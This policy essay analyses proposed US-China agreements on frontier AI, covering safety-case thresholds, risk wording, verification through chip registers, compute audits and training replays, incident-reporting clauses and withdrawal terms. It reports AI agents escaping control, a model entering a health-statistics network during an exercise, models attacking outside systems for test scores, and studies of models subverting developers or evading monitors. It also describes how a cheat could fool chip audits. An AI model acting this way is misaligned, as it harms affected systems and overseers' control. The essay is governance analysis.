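- Argument: without safeguards Heron would add 0.015 attacks a year. The safeguards stop 95% of attackers from getting its help, which leaves 0.00075.
- Evidence: a trial showed that Heron makes novices 2.5 times as successful. In a separate test, 20 experts each spent 40 hours trying to get past the safeguards, and one succeeded.
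- Rebuttal: one success in 20 is compatible with a true rate of 25%, which would leave 0.00375 attacks, almost four times the limit. The expert who succeeded could also post the method online.

The company could respond with a bigger test. For the claim to hold, fewer than one attacker in 15 can get through, and to show that with 95% confidence, the company would have to test 44 experts and see all of them fail. Or it could give only customers it has checked access to Heron's biological abilities, and rewrite the claim. Either way, a reviewer in Beijing would know which number to challenge.

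*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties every safety case to a given context. The safety case above covers Heron only as a product. It doesn't cover theft of the weights or Heron's use inside the company, where the safeguards may be off.

OpenAI has moved towards this approach since its agents' escapes. On 28 September 2026, days after it paused training of its most capable models, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company called "an aspirational north star". Under the guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records, pause a run automatically after a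 serious alarm and penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks. The guidelines do not cover a model's use after training.

These precautions are sensible, but to make a safety case the developer would still have to argue that they are enough for this particular model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that safety cases were now part of the company's process, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The company's own advisory group may examine those decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

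Outsiders will test part of the argument. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces four claims that Apollo Research is to assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One clear case of attempted subversion in internal use would refute the third claim. The first is much harder to establish, because training can reward behaviour that nobody was looking for.

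Hardly anyone has reviewed such cases, whereas a reviewer in aviation can compare a new case with many earlier ones for similar aircraft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that the method was at an early stage, that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of more dangerous future systems, and that developers and regulators lacked the capacity to review the arguments. OpenAI has since called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Without such standards, a Chinese reviewer could reject an American case simply by asking for more evidence.

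### What does "low" mean?

Anthropic uses words to report its overall judgement of the risk from misaligned models. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work "very low but not negligible". In June, the *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) called that model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In September, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Three weeks later, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 also rated this risk "low".

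Anthropic deserves credit for raising a rating in public while releasing a product. But the summaries of these cards attach no probability to the words, so a reader can't tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million, or over what period. The Sonnet 5 card shows that the risk can rise without changing the label. Anthropic attributed the September change to its greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cyber tests. So a company might also use the same word for a risk it has measured well and for one it understands less than it thought, though the first may call for better safeguards and the second for more investigation.

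Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its reasoning as numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that, if it exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A foreign official who had to put numbers on those phrases might choose 2% and 60%, which leaves a 0.8% chance of unmitigated harm. A colleague might choose 0.1% and 70%, which leaves 0.03%. The first estimate exceeds Heron's limit of 0.1%, while the second falls within it.

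The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but is not independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

Developers also base one model's rating on another's. Anthropic relied partly on its "very low" rating for Fable 5, a more capable model, when it judged Claude Opus 5 in July. This saves work and is often reasonable, but a mistake about the first model then affects every model compared with it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was relying on intuition instead. Expert judgement deserves more respect than this complaint gives it, though a rival government would have little reason to trust it.

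### Loss of control has no base rate

Estimates of biological risk can at least start from past attacks, outbreaks and laboratory accidents, but nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Four years without such a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that its annual probability is below 53%. Even that assumes the models stay the same, and the worry is about future models.

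Near misses are a better source, and Koessler and colleagues suggest using them to help set thresholds. The escapes of 2026 showed that some models will attack outside systems in pursuit of a test score, and they evidently changed Anthropic's rating. But AI companies have had no catastrophes, so they can't study how near misses lead to them, as airlines can with crashes. They can't say whether ten more escapes would make a catastrophe slightly more likely or nearly certain.

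A developer can try to avoid estimating the probability of harm by arguing that a model is unable to do serious harm unnoticed. Anthropic's report begins with such a claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Testers can check what a model is able to do more easily than what it would try to do, but the argument gets weaker as models improve. The developer then has to argue that the model wouldn't try to cause harm or that monitoring would stop it, and a capable model might make the evidence for either claim unreliable.

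According to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. If they are right, a perfect score on every alignment test would not complete a safety case. They propose a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which society could raise as confidence in safety methods grows. Two governments could agree on such a limit without first agreeing on a probability of disaster. Critics could fairly call the limit arbitrary, though nobody has yet derived a less arbitrary one.

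### Whose tolerance counts?

Altman and Brockman say that society should decide how far to go, and OpenAI has said that the next steps in self-improving AI should depend on "informed democratic choices". Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits. Leaving the decision to voters and regulators works reasonably well for a bridge or a reactor, where most of the people at risk can vote for the government that approves it. But an epidemic that starts with help from an American model could kill people in Lagos or Jakarta, who have no say in the US government's decisions.

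Whether a regulator counts only its own citizens or everyone can reverse a decision. If Righetti's 12,000 additional deaths a year, valued at $8 million each, fell evenly across the world's population, about 4% of the dead, or 480 people, would be American, a loss of about $4 billion. If the model also brought $50 billion a year in benefits, all of it to Americans, a regulator who counted only Americans would easily approve it, while one who counted everyone would weigh the $50 billion against nearly $100 billion in losses and refuse. Benefits to foreign users would narrow the gap, which is another reason poorer countries want access written into a treaty.

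International law offers some help after harm has occurred. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that damaged farms in the United States, and said that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury in another. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of the injury. A country that objects to a 0.1% chance of an epidemic has no injury to prove yet, and if the epidemic came, it might be impossible to trace to a particular model.

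A treaty could let the most cautious government decide, but then one refusal could halt every frontier model, and a government might refuse for commercial reasons. If each government set its own limit, everyone would be exposed to the risks that the most tolerant government accepted. Governments would more easily accept a shared maximum level of risk that left each country free to be stricter at home, though stricter rules at home would do little to protect a country from a pathogen made abroad.

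The parties would also have to choose between a risk ceiling for each model and one for the whole world. Loss-of-control risks roughly add up, so 20 models that each carry a 0.1% annual risk together carry about 2%. Misuse is different because the same attackers choose among the available models. They will use whichever helps them most and refuses least, so a single badly protected model can determine the overall misuse risk, and improving the safeguards on the other 19 would reduce it little.

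Someone would then have to estimate the risk. Each government could name ten members of a panel, and the treaty could compare its limit with the 75th percentile of the panel's risk estimates, so that serious minority fears counted. But one government's ten members could then block all of the other side's models by reporting high numbers. If the treaty used the median instead, ten optimists and ten pessimists would produce a figure between the two groups' estimates, which hardly anyone on the panel might believe.

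## How would compliance be checked and the definitions kept up to date?

Neither government would take the other's word that it was complying with a limit on risk, whatever the limit. How well each could check on the other depends largely on how physical the thing being checked is. A large data centre, for example, is much harder to hide than an engineer's idea for a better training method.

| What the treaty limits | How a rival would check it | What the rival can see from outside | How ready the methods are |
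|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and large data centres | Chip register, satellites, inspections | Buildings and power supply | Partly usable now |
| Training computation | Workload records, replays of training | Almost nothing | Mostly designs |
| Test results | Joint or observed tests | Results on published weights | Tried among friendly governments |
| Safeguards in use | Forbidden requests sent to the product | Public products only | Usable now for those products |
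| Research activity | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Publications and hiring | No reliable method |

### From chips to research

A chip register gives every advanced AI chip a number at the factory and records each change of owner and location. Inspectors then visit data centres and compare a random sample of chips with the record. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with such a register and later adding random audits and security features inside the chips. He thinks the industry suits this approach because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of countries that restricts nuclear exports, has between six and 59 manufacturers.

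A register would miss chips sold before it began or smuggled afterwards. It would also depend on Beijing's honesty about chips made in China, which will become more numerous as the Chinese industry grows. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because a Chinese company can rent computing power in a third country. TechRadar reported that Washington tightened its rules on overseas data centres in November for this reason.

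Satellites can spot large sites from their power lines and cooling equipment, but how much this helps depends on the treaty's limit. Suppose each chip from the earlier example, which performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP finished in a month would need about 100,000 chips and 150 megawatts, enough for a small city. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need 1,000 chips and 1.5 megawatts, which one office block might use. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore be much harder to police from outside than a treaty with a limit of 10^26. A cheat willing to wait about nine and a half months could also do the larger run at a smaller site, with 10,000 chips and 15 megawatts.

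Inspectors in a declared data centre have to find out what the chips are doing without learning the company's secrets. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to chips picked at random. An idle chip answers in time and a busy one may not, so the auditor learns whether the chip is working but not what it is working on. Suppose a company lists 200,000 chips as idle and secretly trains a model on 4,000 of them, or 2%. Sending 149 puzzles gives the auditor a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the 4,000, by the same arithmetic as for failed test runs. But the company could instead list the 4,000 chips as serving customers. The auditor would then expect them to be busy, so a late answer would not reveal the training.

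In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself. The company training Heron would save the model's weights every hour and immediately give the inspectors a hash of each saved file. Later the inspectors would pick some hours at random and have the company repeat the training from those hours on a machine both sides trusted. Each replay should start from one saved file and reproduce the next. If the company had falsified a tenth of the record, 29 replays would have a 95% chance of exposing it. For a 2,000-hour run, they would add about 1.5% to the computation. The scheme can't reveal a second run on undeclared chips, though, or the computation used to generate training data with another model.

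Each government could test the safeguards on the other country's public AI products without sending inspectors. Chinese officials could open ordinary accounts and ask Heron for forbidden help, and American officials could do the same with Chinese models. A company might recognise those accounts and have its model refuse more requests from them. The larger problem is that outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

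Research is the hardest to check. A government can watch what a laboratory publishes, whom it hires and what it buys, but a laboratory that wants to hide a line of work can stop publishing on it. The evidence then has to come from inspectors' interviews, spies or employees who report their employer. An American engineer who reported their employer would have some legal protection, at least in California, but a Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspectorate about secret work could be prosecuted for espionage.

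In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues found that states could eventually use six largely independent layers of checks. One is security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. But they warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. For now, a treaty could begin with chip declarations and inspections of large sites, but it would have to rely mostly on intelligence gathering to check limits on research.

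### Can a pact work without trust?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", objects that nobody could verify China's compliance. That holds for research and for models that a laboratory keeps to itself, but not for a 150-megawatt data centre. But Sacks also said in May that the US and China might agree on cyber standards because neither wants "rogue actors" to misuse AI, although he expected the results to be limited, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

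Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that Beijing wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. In their view, American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. Their claim that Beijing is eager for arms control is hard to reconcile with Chinese state media's dismissal of Amodei's proposed slowdown as a ploy. But the asymmetry they describe is real. Even without formal checks, Beijing would learn a good deal about American compliance from courts, journalists and departing employees, while Washington would get much less information of this kind from China. An American negotiator should therefore insist on checks that would work even if Chinese courts and newspapers never mentioned a breach.

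Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk through their company Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and concluded that present conditions won't produce a US-China treaty. Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

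The Harris brothers expect Trump and Xi to negotiate a slowdown after a disaster, such as a month-long blackout that affects 93 million people and kills two million. They want Washington to prepare its enforcement tools beforehand. Jeremie Harris says the technology to confirm that China had stopped doesn't yet exist. Its absence is a better argument for starting work on verification than for giving up on it, because the inspection equipment would take far longer to build than the two presidents would have.

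Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact can do without trust if cheating is "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". Wagman chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that reviews countries' controls on money laundering and publicly lists those that fall short. Her condition is easy to put in symbols. If a cheat gains G when nobody notices and loses L when somebody does, and p is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay when

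p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G/(G + L).

If the penalty for cheating is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But the gain from a decisive lead in AI could be ten times any penalty a rival could impose, and then the chance of detection has to exceed 91%. No single method comes close. Six independent checks that each had a 40% chance of catching a cheat would together have a 1 − 0.6^6, or 95%, chance, which is the main attraction of Baker's layers. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, because a government that hid one site well would defeat several of them at once.

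Timing matters as much as the odds of being caught, since a penalty that arrives after the cheat has won does not deter cheating. Wagman therefore wants the parties to agree on early warning signs at which they would slow or pause specified work. Her examples include a fast-growing share of AI research done by AI, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual growth in computing, and methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing. Outsiders can observe only the growth in computing, and only roughly. Evidence of the others is in the developer's own records, so the pact would need inspectors inside the laboratories, which Washington and Beijing would find harder to accept than any other part. An advantage of Wagman's approach is that the two sides need only fear the same few disasters and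 do not have to like each other's laws or values.

### What counts as an incident?

An incident clause needs much less verification than a limit on training, because both sides have reason to use it. Neither wants an accident to look like an act of war. The wording still has to be precise. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies objects to "believe" and "should" in the White House accord, because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. He prefers "will" or "shall". A clause written his way could read:

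"1. A party shall notify the other when an AI system that anyone in its territory trains, tests or operates has entered a computer system in the other's territory without permission, has escaped its operator's control, or has had its weights stolen.

2. A notice is urgent if the AI system is still active, has injured anyone or interrupted a service, or has entered a military, government, health, energy, financial or communications network.

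3. The party shall give urgent notice within six hours, and other notice within 72 hours, of the moment when the operator or the government first has reason to suspect the event.

4. Each party shall keep a contact point, where officials with the power to order a shutdown are on duty at all hours. They shall answer a question about a suspected incident within two hours. Neither party may suspend the contact point because of any other dispute.

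5. Notice does not admit fault and does not excuse an intrusion."

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. To see how the rules would work in a similar case, suppose agents from a Chinese laboratory enter an American system of this kind at 9 a.m. At 1 p.m. a monitoring tool flags traffic to an outside address that the engineer on duty can't explain, which gives the laboratory reason to suspect an incident. Because the agents are in a government health network, Beijing must give notice by 7 p.m., even if they haven't touched any patient's record. If American defenders notice the intrusion at 4 p.m. and ask about it, Beijing must answer by 6 p.m.

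The Americans can also test Beijing's answer. If Beijing reports that the laboratory has shut the agents down, the traffic should stop. If the traffic continues, either the report was false or somebody else is attacking. Beijing could still disguise a deliberate attack as an accident, so the fifth paragraph leaves Washington free to respond. A series of similar "accidents" would also soon stop being believable.

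The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when it is first suspected, because confirmation can take a long time. OpenAI did not connect its test with the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after the attack ended. Reporting on suspicion will produce false alarms, but this is a minor drawback as long as both sides get used to them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking", and a contact point that handles a few minor reports each month would help build one.

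### What the planned channel leaves open

Nothing made public about the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up corresponds to any of the five paragraphs. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

Neither side has an obvious official to answer the call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese bodies with a stake in the subject, from the cyberspace regulator to the army, but none clearly empowered to evaluate frontier AI risk. In the United States, several agencies are competing to lead a testing process that is still voluntary and incomplete. Washington may also not know about an incident in time to pass it on, because the White House accord doesn't require companies to report incidents and California's reports go to the state.

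The channel's place in the bureaucracy is also a weakness. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November and that preparations were going through the machinery for trade talks. No account of the session has come to light. A tariff dispute could interrupt a contact point that belongs to the trade negotiators. Beijing has suspended a hotline over a political dispute before, in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It agreed to restore the hotline only in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to work on crisis communication. The channel might be more stable with them, although the suspended hotline shows that military contacts can lapse too.

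R Street, a free-market think tank, argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that the talks should continue without signed agreements, binding commitments or "verifiable metrics." It also objects to the Treasury setting technical norms for AI safety. It prefers the Cold War hotline as a model, but Washington and Moscow set up that hotline with a signed memorandum, whose annex specified the equipment and the route of the cable. A written definition of an incident would not limit any company's research, so even R Street's supporters could reasonably accept one.

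### Who may change the numbers

Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. A number that the parties fixed t months ago is then out of date by a factor of

2^(t/4).

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^3 = 8 between yearly reviews. If a new threshold then takes six months to bind, as a change under the Montreal Protocol does, the factor reaches 2^4.5, or about 23. Say the best models can complete hacking tasks that take an expert one hour, and the parties cautiously set the threshold at eight hours. Models would reach that threshold by the next review and be at about 23 hours when a new one took effect. Reviewing every three months, with a one-month delay, would limit the growth to a factor of 2.

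Only some definitions go out of date quickly. A schedule of hacking tests may be useless within months, but a limit of one additional attack in a thousand years will mean the same in 2030 as it does today. The parties could therefore put the numbers that go out of date fastest in a technical annex and let someone other than heads of government revise them.

A scientific panel like the ozone treaty's would be the simplest body to revise the definitions. It could recommend new tests every quarter but would have no laboratory to try them in. A network of national testing institutes could try out each new test in its own laboratories before recommending it. However, the existing network has no legal power, and China is not a member.

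Belfield's International AI Agency would set safeguards, monitor whether states complied, and promote research and access to the technology, much as the nuclear agency does. It would grow out of the institutes' network. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would support it by allowing only countries that met its standards to import the best chips. That gives most countries a strong reason to cooperate, though China's reason weakens each year as it learns to make its own chips. In 2024, Belfield expected that building these institutions might take years or decades.

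Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international body certify jurisdictions instead of companies. Its inspectors would check whether a country's own regulator enforced the agreed standards, so they would never need to inspect Heron themselves. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and withhold chips from those countries. The proposal is modeled on arrangements in aviation and shipping, and it resembles the money-laundering reviews that Wagman worked on. It would probably work well on medium-sized countries, but few governments would stop trading with the United States or China because an inspector found that their regulators weren't enforcing the standards.

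Letting experts revise a number is quick, but it may bind a government to a judgement it disagrees with. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts that would decide when to relax a limit on training. He notes that governments might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or might be more or less cautious. They would see such a council as a loss of sovereignty and be less likely to join the agreement. Requiring states to consent to each change avoids this problem but takes longer, and the delay benefits whichever side gains from keeping the old number.

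An AI treaty could borrow a compromise from shipping, where many changes to international safety rules take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. The panel could vote on its own to replace a test that no longer works, since this changes only the evidence. A new capability threshold could take effect after 30 days unless the United States or China objected. The objector would have to propose its own figure, and the stricter of the two would apply until the governments agreed. A change that would by itself stop a model, or that would alter the limit on risk, would still need both governments' signatures. Without that requirement, both would probably reject the rest.

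### Leaving the agreement

Governments are more willing to join an agreement they can leave. Finke surveyed earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None stated the conditions that would fulfill its purpose and end it. Their exit terms mainly covered states that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommends a five-year term for a limit on training computation. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and these would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. A state could also withdraw at four months' notice after extraordinary events.

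The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up. Finke imagines such a country acquiring enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, so he argues that members should be able to withdraw in that time. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw. This reasoning favours the member that wants to leave. The members that stay would want longer notice, because a state planning to withdraw could order its chips and prepare its data before telling anyone.

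The fixed term has a similar weakness, which Finke partly acknowledges, because developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last year preparing to race. A government that wanted out could also get out by rejecting every proposed condition until the five years were over. A treaty could make the extension automatic unless both leading powers voted to end it. That would be safer if the danger was real, but it would be harder to persuade governments to sign.

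Finke also considers relaxing the limit after a period without AI incidents, but he finds this would be weak evidence of safety without the limit. A state or company that wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. The incident-free period might also never begin, since one repository counted 370 incidents in 2025.

Most arms-control treaties let the withdrawing state decide what counts as an extraordinary event. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing missile threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still don't recognise its withdrawal. An AI agreement could reduce such disputes by listing the events that allow withdrawal, such as a run above the limit by a non-member or a confirmed breach by a member.

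The agreement needs a separate rule for suspension. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. Before it expired, Russia suspended its participation and accused Washington of breaking the treaty. Drafters could let each side suspend only a duty that the other had broken. If Beijing refused an inspection, Washington could refuse one too, but it would still have to protect its model weights.

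### Responding to a breach

Finke assumes that members can't physically stop each other from cheating, so the main penalty is a damaged reputation. Some researchers would go further and build data centres that run only while every party supplies a digital key, so that any of them could halt the others' training by withholding its own. This would make the penalty for a breach much more severe. But it would also let Beijing switch off American data centres during a crisis over Taiwan, and let Washington switch off Chinese ones, so neither government is likely to accept it for more than a few of the largest training sites.

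A series of escalating responses is more plausible. The accuser could first ask a question that the other side must answer within a week. If the answer was unsatisfactory, inspectors could visit the site within another two weeks. If they found a breach or the accused turned them away, the accuser could withhold benefits such as chips, then suspend the matching duty, and finally withdraw. The early steps protect a country that has done nothing wrong, since a building that looks like a secret data centre may be an aluminium smelter.

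The ladder also has to be quick. If a hidden run goes unnoticed for three months and the first two steps take three weeks, the cheat has gained almost four months, about one doubling of capability. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If the United States caught a Chinese breach this quickly, its lead might shrink but not disappear, while a breach that lasted a year could put China ahead.

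The parties should keep the contact point open whatever else they suspend, because an escaped agent would look most like an attack in the weeks after one government has accused the other of cheating.
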